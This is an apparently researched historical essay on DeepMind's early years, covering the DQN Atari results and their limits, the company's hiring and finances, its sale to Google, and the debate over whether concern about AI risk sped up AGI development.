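By February 2015 Mnih and colleagues had results for 49 games, and DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them. They defined human level as 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score, on the scale used in the table's last column, and DQN reached it on 29 games. With longer training and a larger network, DQN now exceeded that level on Q*bert and Space Invaders, but still fell short on Seaquest. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a labyrinth.

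The networks had learned to anticipate rewards as well as react to the screen. In Seaquest, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before DQN's torpedo hit it, and then fell back. In Space Invaders, DQN assigned a high value to a screen full of enemies. It did the same for a nearly empty screen, because clearing the last few enemies brings on a new full one.

In the most famous example, from Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball bounced around and destroyed many bricks by itself. According to PBS, the research team had not thought of this strategy. Mnih told PBS that DQN failed at games that needed planning and foresight, such as Ms. Pac-Man.

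### One method, many networks

The Atari results in *Nature* came from 49 networks, one for each game, though readers could easily have imagined a single program that played them all. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) pointed out that each network's vision and strategy were specialised for its own game.

DeepMind had claimed only that a single algorithm could learn all the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate goal from training an agent that copes with new versions of its task. DQN made real progress on the first goal. It worked on dozens of video games without a redesign, whereas Tesauro's backgammon method had largely failed on other board games.

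Shane Legg's writings support both sides. His formula for universal intelligence scores an agent separately in each environment, so an agent that learns each one from scratch can still do well. But in 2011, when he described what would signal that human-level AI was approaching, he included the ability to transfer understanding from one game to another, which DQN lacked.

### Montezuma's Revenge

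DQN learns from rewards, so it has to come across some before it can learn. In six of the seven games from 2013, even random play scored a few points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key. To reach it, the player has to go down two ladders, cross the screen and a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder.

Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, blamed DQN's failure mainly on its random exploration. If reaching the key took 100 decisions and half of the available actions were acceptable each time, a player acting at random would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. Standing still also carries no penalty in this game, while in Pong it quickly loses points. A person, unlike DQN, already knows to try going up or down a ladder.

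Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a person's game and started the program from them, so that some rewards were nearby. The program then did much better than random play, but the person had already done the hardest exploring.

DeepMind solved the problem without learning from human games in 2020. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first program to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games that had become the standard set. The program gives itself extra reward for reaching new situations, so it keeps exploring when the score does not change. It also adjusts the weight it gives to novelty and how far ahead it looks, according to what works in each game.

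Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human. The player gets a reward only at the end, so missing a gate early affects the reward only much later. Agent57 could use a discount as high as 0.9999, which gives a reward 10,000 decisions away about the same weight that DQN's 0.99 gave a reward 100 decisions away.

For a company trying to build general intelligence, a complete failure at one game may be more informative than a very high score at another, but average scores had hidden such failures. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher average than Agent57 even though it did no better than random play at the game Venture.

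### Thirty-eight days of practice

DQN needed far more practice than a person. In 2013 it trained on each game for more than 90 times as long as the human's two hours. In 2015 it trained for 38 days, which *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* put at almost 500 times the human's experience. Even so, DQN scored less than 10 per cent of the human level on Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. An improved version reached about 46 per cent after 231 hours, but after two hours it was barely better than random play.

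DeepMind's answer was that the human started with relevant knowledge. A 2015 post on Google Research's blog pointed out that people who try Breakout for the first time already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. This explains much of the gap, but it also means that a program without such knowledge needs to learn where mistakes do little harm, which is possible in an emulator but usually not in a hospital or a factory.

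Agent57 needed even more practice. It passed the human on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but on Skiing it took 78 billion, which is about 41 years of play at normal speed. Researchers have since reduced the amount considerably. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a program called MEME scored about 96,000 on Q*bert after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 had scored about 3,800 after a billion. But 200 million frames is still 38 days of play, as much as DQN had in 2015.

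### How good was the human?

The human "expert" in the 2013 paper had practised for about two hours, which is enough to become competent at most of these games but hardly enough to master them, and lost to the computer opponent at Pong by three points. Toromanoff and colleagues described the human baseline that researchers took from the 2015 paper as a beginner's, and compared it with the world records for 58 games. If the baseline counts as 100 per cent, the median record is about 4,400 per cent. Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, had a median of about 200 per cent, superhuman by that baseline, but only 4.2 per cent when measured against the records, and it beat the record on only two games.

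World records are a harsh standard, because specialists set them over many hours of play, while researchers usually stop a test game after 30 minutes. DeepMind's human scores in 2013 were also much higher than those the Alberta group had published with its Atari software. Badia and colleagues accepted that the usual baseline might underestimate people, but defended it as a measure of reasonable performance, which seems fair. The DQN papers support the claim that the program matched a competent player at many games, but not that it matched the best players.

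The best programs have since closed much of the gap. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a program called LBC scores on average more than 11,000 per cent of the usual human baseline and about 77 per cent of the world records.

### When the game gets easier

An agent can also score highly without understanding the game well. Blüml and colleagues trained or collected several kinds of agent, including DQN, and tested them on altered Atari games without further training. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

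They also recruited more than 120 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores fell on most of them, often steeply. IMPALA, a DeepMind program that Legg had helped to develop, was the most robust of the standard agents, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 games.

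In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching its opponent. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after hitting the ball, agents that had mastered the game started to miss. The 2015 paper had said that agents must learn to "generalize past experience to new situations", but Blüml and colleagues concluded that their agents had not done so.

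In October 2026, some of the same researchers returned to the question in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote more than 45 Atari games to make them much faster and easy for anyone to alter. They trained agents on 15 of the games and again found that scores usually fell on altered versions. They say the Atari collection is still the most widely used test in reinforcement learning and is "far from being solved".

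The second study shares authors with the first, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be, and it tested only one standard learning method. The comparison with people also favours the people, who already know what a road or a ball is. Still, it is hard to explain why the agents scored lower on easier versions of the games if they had understood the originals. An Atari score is therefore good evidence that a learning method can master a fixed game, but only weak evidence that the resulting player could cope with a slightly different one.

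### The Breakout demonstration and Google

Few people asked such questions in 2013, when it was news that the method worked at all. Plaat, who had worked on game-playing programs since writing his thesis, recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games. Many students had tried them and failed. He describes the Atari result as a shock. He was writing after AlphaGo's success, which may have made the earlier result look more important, but the 2013 paper describes much the same scepticism.

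DeepMind showed the program in public more than a year before the *Nature* paper. According to the Substack *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history, a crowd watched it play Breakout in December 2013 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The audience may not have seen the famous tunnel, which DeepMind's paper from that month does not mention.

The conference demonstration is unlikely to have first attracted Google to DeepMind, though the Atari work often gets the credit for the purchase. Google's appointees took over the board on 24 January 2014, less than two months after the demonstration, and a deal of that size usually takes longer to negotiate. DeepMind could have shown Google the program privately before the conference, since it already had results for seven games when it applied for a patent on 5 December 2013.

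The LessWrong *Book review* offers a rival explanation, that Elon Musk may have helped prompt the purchase by boasting to Larry Page about his investment in DeepMind. Both accounts could be true, since a boast might have drawn Page's attention and a working program might have convinced Google's engineers. If Google was mainly paying for DeepMind's staff, as Re/code reported, the Atari program was the best public evidence of what they could do.

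Google had little use for a program that played Breakout, but in the 2015 blog post, Hassabis and his colleague Dharshan Kumaran suggested that this kind of technology might one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

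## How was the company run, and why was venture money no longer enough by 2013?

From 2011 to 2013 DeepMind was a small research laboratory with little or no income. When Google bought it, the company had about 70 staff and probably enough cash for at least another year. The founders sold because they wanted to grow faster than venture capital seemed likely to allow. Deep learning researchers were becoming very expensive, the company's largest investor had decided not to invest more, and Demis Hassabis disliked the time he had to spend raising money.

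### An attic on Russell Square

Hodson writes that the company worked in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. Its small-company accounts did not have to include its headcount, but this can be roughly estimated from its spending. The reported funding rounds and cash suggest that DeepMind spent about £3 million by the end of 2012. If each person cost £100,000 a year in pay, rent and equipment (an assumed figure), that would have paid for an average of 13 people over 27 months.

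Estimates of DeepMind's staff at the time of the sale conflict. The data company DueDil put the number between 50 and 75, according to Business Insider. In 2017 Hassabis recalled about 100, but according to a DeepMind job advertisement from December 2016, also quoted by Business Insider, the company had grown from 70 to more than 350 people in two and a half years. That would mean 70 people in mid-2014, some months after the sale. DeepMind is unlikely to have shrunk under Google, so Hassabis's figure is probably too high. On any of these numbers, most of the growth before the sale came in 2013.

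Outsiders knew so little about the company that reporters gave different founding years. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, gave 2012, and City A.M. gave 2011. Even after the sale, DeepMind worried that publicity about its staff would help rivals such as Facebook hire them away, according to Business Insider's *The 21 smartest AI scientists working at Google DeepMind*. Business Insider identified the scientists anyway from the research papers listed on DeepMind's website. The Atari paper of December 2013 had also given the names and email addresses of its seven authors.

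### Where the researchers came from

Few university groups had worked on deep learning before 2012, and DeepMind hired from several of them. Five of its early recruits co-wrote the Atari paper.

| Recruit | Where he came from | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | New York University, under the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, then the electronics company NEC's American research laboratory | Networks that learn to recognise images |
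| Volodymyr Mnih | The University of Toronto, under Geoffrey Hinton | Training large networks on graphics chips |
| Alex Graves | Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA in Lugano, then Hinton's group in Toronto | Networks that process sequences, such as handwriting and speech |
| Daan Wierstra | Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA | Reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods |
| David Silver | The University of Alberta, under Richard Sutton, then UCL | Reinforcement learning and the game of Go |

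Besides Graves and Wierstra, DeepMind hired Tom Schaul from Schmidhuber's group, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a statement by USI, the university in Lugano. Shane Legg probably already knew some of these people, because he had earned his doctorate at IDSIA, with the degree awarded by USI.

Silver had co-founded the games studio Elixir with Hassabis and served as its chief technology officer. In 2004 he left for Alberta, where he helped develop the methods behind the first programs to play Go at master level on a small board. He held a Royal Society research fellowship and taught at UCL before joining DeepMind full-time in 2013.

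Hodson credits DeepMind's early hiring success partly to its location, since many recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were paying less attention. That explanation fits the hires from Lugano, but Kavukcuoglu and Mnih came from North America, where DeepMind had to compete with those companies directly. Kavukcuoglu stayed and was DeepMind's vice-president of research by 2019.

### Academic habits, company goals

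In the Atari project, DeepMind combined academic research with direction from management. Silver and Martin Riedmiller were experts in reinforcement learning, while Mnih and Kavukcuoglu knew how to train large networks on images. At DeepMind they worked on a single program and used a test that suited the founders' plan for general intelligence.

The researchers published the method, as academics would, but the company applied for a patent first. It filed on 5 December 2013, and the public version of the paper by Mnih and colleagues is dated 19 December. The order matters because in Europe inventors generally cannot patent what they have already made public.

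DeepMind evidently let some of its researchers work on things other than games. In January 2014 Wierstra and two colleagues released a method for training networks to generate images, which had no obvious connection to Atari or to any product. Learning to generate images could still help an agent imagine situations, as Hassabis wanted. Because the company hoped to build every part of a general intelligence, it could justify a very wide range of research.

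### Simulations, e-commerce and games

Collins (2014), in *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million*, noted that DeepMind's website gave no details of its commercial applications in simulations, e-commerce and games. Business Insider reported at the time of the sale that the company had made several e-commerce applications and games, but it did not name any and may have been paraphrasing the website.

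The likely purpose was to earn money for research. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a business model in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its scientists. His interest in simulations went back at least to his school days, when he told Mustafa Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to help solve its hardest social problems. E-commerce also suited the company's methods, because a program that recommends products can treat each recommendation as an action and each purchase as a reward.

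Games were an unreliable way to fund a laboratory, as Hassabis knew from Elixir. To run a games business, the company would also have had to pay programmers and designers long before any game went on sale. The projects did give the founders something to say when investors asked about products.

They did not grow into a lasting business. In 2016 all of DeepMind's £40.2 million in revenue came from work for other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*.

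### How long would the money last?

According to Companies House, DeepMind filed two sets of accounts before the sale, the first to 30 September 2011 and the second to 31 December 2012. As a small company, it did not have to publish its profit or loss, so any estimate of its spending has to start from its reported cash and the money it had raised.

DeepMind had hardly any income, so its losses to the end of 2012 would have been about the same as its spending, or £3 million. It probably had about £14 million in cash at that point, and reports of what it raised in 2013 range from about £13 million to £25 million. If it employed an average of 50 people that year at £100,000 each, it spent £5 million and ended the year with between £22 million and £34 million.

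The table shows how long that would have supported 70 people. The first two costs per person are assumptions. The third is close to what DeepMind paid under Google in 2016, when staff and related costs were £104.7 million, or about £300,000 for each of the 350 people it had at the end of the year.

| Yearly cost per person | Yearly spending | Time until £22 million ran out | Time until £34 million ran out |
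|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £7 million | 38 months | 58 months |
| £200,000 | £14 million | 19 months | 29 months |
| £300,000 | £21 million | 13 months | 19 months |

Even in the table's worst case, DeepMind could have kept going for a year after the sale without raising more money. This supports Hodson's view that Hassabis did not need to sell, since there was "plenty of cash on hand". But the table's estimates hold only if the company stopped hiring. Employing the 350 people it had by the end of 2016 would have used up £34 million in less than a year, even at the lowest cost per person.

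### What a deep learning researcher was worth

Of all DeepMind's costs, the founders had the least control over pay. In December 2012, two months after the University of Toronto network won the image recognition contest, Hinton and the two students who had built it auctioned their newly formed company. Google won with a bid of $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each of the three. DeepMind also bid, but it could only offer its own shares and soon dropped out.

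Google could put such researchers to work immediately. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, pointed out in a news article archived by News Sniffer that deep learning was very useful for finding patterns in large datasets, of which Google had many. A start-up had to pay the same researchers with its investors' money, years before their work could earn anything.

A blogger who worked in machine learning was at first astonished that Google would pay $500 million for DeepMind (Marginally Interesting, 2014). He changed his mind when he considered that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world had mastered the technology at this level, and that Google might be getting 50 of them. That would be $10 million each, less than Google had paid for each member of the Toronto group. DeepMind had about 70 employees in total, so the reported prices of $400 million to $650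 million come to between $6 million and $9 million per employee.

Such prices made DeepMind harder to keep independent and more valuable to a buyer. Google also gave the founders and early employees a financial reason to stay after the sale. Hodson wrote in 2019 that they were only then approaching the point when they could leave with their money from the deal.

### The need for computers

The Atari work shows how quickly the need for computing power could grow. The 2015 paper covered seven times as many games as the 2013 one, with five times as much training for each, so a complete set of results took 35 times as many frames. The larger network and the many additional runs to test parts of the method required still more computing power.

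This was still small compared with Google Brain's 16,000-core experiment on YouTube images. DeepMind could have rented computers, but it would have paid a commercial price for machines that Google already owned. Hodson lists computing power and access to Google's cash flow as the main benefits of the deal, and Google's promise to supply enough computing power appears to have been the deciding factor for Hassabis. That promise also counted against Elon Musk's rival attempt to buy the company.

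### Thiel stops investing

According to Sebastian Mallaby's history, by late 2012 Peter Thiel thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. His objection to the price is easy to understand, because his firm had bought its first shares when DeepMind was worth only a few million pounds. His other objection is odd, because a company that openly set out to build AGI was still far from conventional, even though deep learning had begun to win over researchers that autumn.

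His decision made it harder to raise money from others. Founders Fund was the largest shareholder and had a partner on the board, so it knew the company better than almost any outsider. When such an investor declines to buy more shares, new investors have reason to wonder why. A fund that has finished investing also has more to gain from a sale, since it usually profits only when someone buys its shares.

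DeepMind raised money without him in the spring of 2013, but each round took up Hassabis's time. The company issued new shares on eight separate dates in its second and third rounds, and before each agreement someone had to explain to investors why a laboratory with no product needed more money. According to Mallaby, Hassabis resented this as a distraction from science and was willing to give up a good deal of control to escape it.

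Hodson reports that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. If so, the talks must have overlapped with the third round or begun soon after it. The company had just received new money, so a sudden cash crisis is an unlikely reason for the sale. It seems more likely that the founders chose to sell because they expected each future round to be larger and harder to raise than the last.

### Why Hassabis turned down Facebook

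Facebook offered more money than Google, according to Mallaby. Hassabis turned the offer down after talking to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he concluded that Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

This mattered because AGI might take another 15 years or more, and an owner who saw AI as one promising technology among several could move the money elsewhere. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, seemed less likely to lose interest. According to Hodson, Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

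Reports from 2014 give slightly different accounts. Business Insider wrote that DeepMind had been in serious talks with Facebook late in 2013 and that Page helped Google win. Marginally Interesting relayed talk from a deep learning workshop that the discussions with Facebook had led nowhere, and guessed that Facebook wanted to hire a few researchers without buying the whole company. USI cited analysts in the *Financial Times* who believed Google had offered better terms.

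Google's terms could have been better even if its price was lower, so these analysts do not necessarily contradict Mallaby. The guess about hiring is harder to reconcile with a higher bid, but it came from someone outside the talks. The story about Zuckerberg probably comes from Hassabis, and it flatters him by portraying him as putting his mission before money. Still, DeepMind's choice of Google fits his long-standing lack of interest in products.

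According to City A.M., DeepMind would stay in London and report to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had also agreed to set up a board to prevent abuse of the technology.

### Could DeepMind have stayed independent?

DeepMind's later losses suggest how much money it would have needed to grow as it did. The 2016 figure comes from Quartz, the 2017 figure from Hodson, and the 2019 figure from Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020). The 2018 figure is calculated from Bloomberg's statement that losses rose by 1.4 per cent in 2019.

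| Year | Revenue, mostly or entirely from Alphabet | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40 million | £124 million |
| 2017 | £54 million | £282 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million |

The losses for these four years total about £1.35 billion, 32 times the £42 million that DeepMind had reportedly raised from investors before the sale. Google could absorb them, and Bloomberg reports that one of Google's Irish subsidiaries waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind. An independent DeepMind would also have needed other customers to replace the revenue it received from Alphabet.

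However, these figures show what DeepMind spent with a rich owner, and it could have managed on less. An independent DeepMind would have hired more slowly and looked harder for income. It might still have produced AlphaGo, whose success in 2016 would have done far more to persuade investors than a program that played Breakout.

Investors later paid for research on this scale at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI started in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion but received much less than that in its first years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Anthropic's first round, led by former DeepMind director Jaan Tallinn, raised $124 million in 2021, more than DeepMind had raised in its three rounds combined.

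OpenAI and Anthropic's fundraising is weaker evidence of what was possible in 2014. By the time Microsoft and Anthropic's backers invested, AlphaGo had made AI famous and large language models had begun to look useful. OpenAI's first donors were also partly reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, so the same money might not have been available if DeepMind had never sold. Both companies came to rely on technology giants for cash and computers, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (March 2026) argued that DeepMind still had an advantage over both because its parent company had so much cash.

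Staying independent would also have reduced the founders' control. If DeepMind had been worth £240 million, roughly the lowest reported sale price, and had sold £100 million of new shares, the founders' combined stake would have fallen from 31 per cent to 22, and the company would soon have needed to sell more. DeepMind could probably have survived independently for several more years if it had stayed small. To grow to hundreds of researchers, it would have needed far more money than anyone had yet offered without asking to own the whole company.

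## Did concern about AI risk slow DeepMind down or speed it up?

Concern about AI risk probably sped DeepMind up in its early years. People who worried about superintelligence helped the founders reach their first large investor, and no public evidence suggests that the founders held back any research before 2014 because they thought it dangerous. It is much harder to tell whether this brought AGI any closer, or whether it did harm.

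### Why build something dangerous?

Shane Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century, yet he helped start a company to build it. The usual argument for this is that somebody will build AGI anyway and whoever builds it first will have the most say over how safe it is, so people who understand the danger should try to be first. The founders left no known document from 2010 that makes this argument in full. But Metz and colleagues reported that the founders thought their understanding of the dangers made them uniquely able to protect the world, which is close to the same argument.

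This argument is weak because a careful newcomer also changes the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer who reaches AGI first has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If a careful laboratory joins a field of careless developers and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. But the new laboratory publishes its methods and pushes its rivals to spend more, which leaves everyone less time to work on safety. If the lost time makes both kinds of developer 10 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster, the overall risk returns to 30 per cent.

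The argument is therefore strongest when a race is already under way, and in 2010 there hardly was one. Hassabis later said he had expected no competition for four or five years. If so, fear of being overtaken was not a pressing reason to start, though it could still have been a reason to build an early lead.

The argument also depends on the assumption that somebody will build AGI. *The Infinity Man*, The Chip Letter's review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, makes a related complaint. The reviewer thinks the book reassures readers that they would rather see Hassabis build AGI first than Elon Musk or OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. That reassurance does not answer whether anyone should be trying to build it at all.

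### One project, far ahead of the rest

Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by having a single team get far ahead. A project that reaches superintelligence first and faces no rival is called a singleton. Mallaby likens the secluded research centre that Hassabis sometimes imagined to the secret camp in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs.

Jaan Tallinn, who sat on DeepMind's board, said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, in April 2026 that Hassabis had for a while planned to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use up the lead making the situation safer. A laboratory two years ahead of its rivals could spend up to two years on safety before they caught up. Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011, so he was well placed to know his thinking, but he did not say when Hassabis held this view.

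The plan depended on rivals staying well behind. The best researchers had to join one team instead of starting their own, and rivals had to be unable to copy the leader's methods. DeepMind kept its website to a single page, but in December 2013 it published a full description of its Atari program. Publishing helped it recruit academics but also reduced its lead.

The plan also depended on the leaders recognising the right moment to stop, before the system became dangerous, and on DeepMind's owners letting them. By 2013 the founders held only half the board seats, and the largest shareholder was a venture fund that needed to make a profit.

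The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German programme turned out to be far behind, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. Despite wartime secrecy, spies at the New Mexico laboratory passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. DeepMind, a London start-up, had far less power than a wartime government to keep secrets or stop its staff from leaving.

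In 2009 Legg had already called a similar plan almost certain to fail. Tallinn says Hassabis's strategy stopped working once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. People and ideas move between these companies, so none gets very far ahead. A company that slows down alone just drops out of the race.

### Safety work before 2014

Little is known about what DeepMind did about safety before the sale.

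| Type of activity | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Legg's thesis discussed the danger, but he finished it in 2008 | Any DeepMind paper on AI safety from 2010 to 2013 |
| Posts and interviews | Legg answered LessWrong's questions about AI risk in June 2011 | Any public statement on the subject by the company |
| Internal rules | Nothing | Any rule about what to publish or when to stop |
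| Board discussions | Tallinn, who invested because he feared AI, was a director from December 2011 | Minutes, or any detailed account of a discussion |
| Advisers | David Silver advised on research | Any adviser appointed to work on safety |
| Terms of the sale | Google agreed to set up an ethics board | The text of the agreement |

These gaps do not show that nothing happened, since private companies rarely publish their minutes or internal rules. A program that played Pong also needed little safety work. The lack of safety papers from these years is consistent with Legg's plan to leave most safety work until there was a promising design, but also with a company that gave safety little thought, and outsiders could not tell which was true. One of DeepMind's first well-known papers on safety, about agents that people can safely interrupt, came out in 2016.

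The ethics board is the best evidence that the founders' concern affected a business decision. But they asked for it when they sold the company, so it did not restrict their earlier research.

### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays around 2008, while still at Skype, and wrote his own software to put them in order. He was sceptical at first. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he changed his mind in March 2009 after four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport.

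He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer the technology towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. In a 2024 interview on Manifold, he said he also wanted a voice in the companies. He tried not to speed them up, so he always stayed a small investor.

These aims are hard to combine. Tallinn's money displaces someone else's only if another investor would have bought the same shares; otherwise it adds to what the company can spend. A small investor also displaces little. At £3.50 a share, a rough lower bound on the average price later investors paid, Tallinn's 1 per cent of DeepMind would have cost about £570,000, or between 1 and 2 per cent of all the money the company raised. He may have paid more or less, but his money can hardly have made much difference to the company's speed.

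SCAI's conference biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him a former "investor director" of DeepMind. As a director he could question the founders about their plans and vote on major decisions, though he could not block anything by himself. No public account describes him changing a decision there before the sale. In 2026 he said that he saw himself as someone who tries to catalyse good things, and that he did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do.

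The introduction to another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, gives two reasons for his investments. He backs the teams he thinks most likely to make AI safe, and he wants a voice in organisations that he fears will take too much risk. It does not say which reason applied to DeepMind. If he invested for the second reason, his investment was less of an endorsement than other investors may have assumed.

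In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that the strategy, which he called "Plan A," had failed. He meant AI companies in general, and was speaking shortly after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided acting on their concerns in public.

Tallinn had nevertheless repeated the strategy after DeepMind, leading Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another laboratory was also "proliferation". He has defended the investment by arguing that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, and that his profits pay for his donations to safety work. The first argument is weaker for DeepMind, whose founders had great difficulty raising money at the start.

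### The charge of acceleration

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The tweet, quoted by Smoking Robot (2023), credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded when few people took AGI seriously. Altman had no part in that funding, and he had reason to tease one of his fiercest critics. But people inside the movement said much the same. *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes a LessWrong post by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run the site. It says that people worried about AI played a "pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably had a large effect on how soon AGI would arrive. The writer would feel better about a world without any of the three, though with a good deal of uncertainty.

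In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay later debated on LessWrong, Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the fullest case that people who fear AI caused what they wanted to prevent, by persuading entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful. DeepMind is his first example, because Peter Thiel and Tallinn both had ties to the movement. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two of the movement's leaders in 2013 whether their publicity might speed up the research. Both thought it plausible, he says, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this. Other critics on LessWrong saw a pattern in 2025 in which founders of an AI company talk about safety, which helps them recruit staff and raise money, and later come to depend on a technology giant.

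The charge holds only if the help mattered, the work would otherwise have come later, and later would have been safer.

### Did the help matter?

At the very beginning, concern about AI risk almost certainly sped DeepMind up. Alton says in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder. Thiel's fund supplied most of the first round, and Mallaby says the founders had no other plan. The names of its wealthy backers also made DeepMind more credible.

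The best counterargument is that DeepMind could also raise money elsewhere. Horizons Ventures, which had no known ties to the movement, became a major investor before the sale. But nobody has identified an investor ready to take Thiel's place in 2010. Without him, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, or Hassabis might have pursued AI in a university.

Landau-Taylor is less convincing when he calls Tallinn a "critical" early investor, because Tallinn supplied little of the money. Thiel, who supplied far more, was more impatient for AI than worried about it. Both he and the people who feared AI believed that AGI was possible, and that belief helped DeepMind raise money more than worry about the consequences did.

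### Would the work have come later?

Other researchers were close to DeepMind's early results. Most parts of its Atari program came from outside the company, and someone else would probably have combined them within a few years. Google Brain also started without DeepMind's help, and its researchers later invented the transformer.

But the charge is about when AGI arrives. Suppose three laboratories would reach it in 2030, 2032 and 2035 (invented dates). Without the first, AGI would arrive two years later, in 2032, but removing the third would make no difference. Now suppose the first laboratory's papers and competition had sped up each of the others by three years. Without that laboratory, AGI would arrive in 2035, five years later. A laboratory can therefore have a large effect through its rivals, even if they could easily have done its research themselves.

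In *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it sooner or later. That may be true, but it leaves open how much later. Another commenter thinks OpenAI sped up progress, and asks whether warnings about AI had any other effect as large. For DeepMind, the answer depends largely on how far it caused OpenAI's founding. The records can show who paid for DeepMind and what its researchers published, but not when other people would have done the same work. The second premise is plausible, but nobody can reliably estimate the effect in years.

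### Would later have been safer?

Landau-Taylor does not think so. He believes that American institutions have been getting less competent, so delaying AGI could mean it arrives under a worse government. He also sees no good reason to expect AGI soon. His complaint is therefore that the movement failed by its own standards, not that DeepMind did harm. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted Habryka and Pace on Marginal Revolution, also accepted that the movement had been remarkably influential, but he congratulated it.

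The most popular reply to Landau-Taylor in the LessWrong discussion, also titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, was that he had misunderstood why people want to slow AI down. Most hope to use the time for research on alignment, or making an AI's goals match what people want. Unlike good government, such research tends to build up over the years. Another participant doubted that even a century of it would be enough. A further difficulty, which Tallinn has pointed out, is that companies quickly use almost every advance in safety to make their systems more capable.

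A delay might also leave fewer people paying attention to the risks. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history with no AI-risk movement and no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In that history, most people first learn about language models in 2025, when businesses start using them for back-office work, and nobody discusses catastrophic risks. The story is fiction, not evidence of what would have happened, but it illustrates how AI could arrive later without being safer.

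DeepMind's defenders can also say that leaders who worry about safety changed how the industry behaves. Tallinn noted in 2026 that Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had both called for some kind of slowdown that January. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Hassabis later asked for an American standards body to govern companies that build the most advanced models. But the same post says that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. It also says Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this sort of thing would not happen. The founders' concern has clearly influenced what the industry's leaders say, but there is much less evidence that it restrains their companies.

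Tallinn thinks many of these leaders are sincere, but he also sees a practical advantage in talking about the danger, because many of the best researchers take it seriously and are reluctant to work for someone who dismisses it. He suggests this is partly why Mark Zuckerberg had to pay billions to attract talent to Meta. If he is right, a laboratory known for worrying about AI can hire better people and build it faster.

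## How far did DeepMind's sale to Google lead to the founding of OpenAI?

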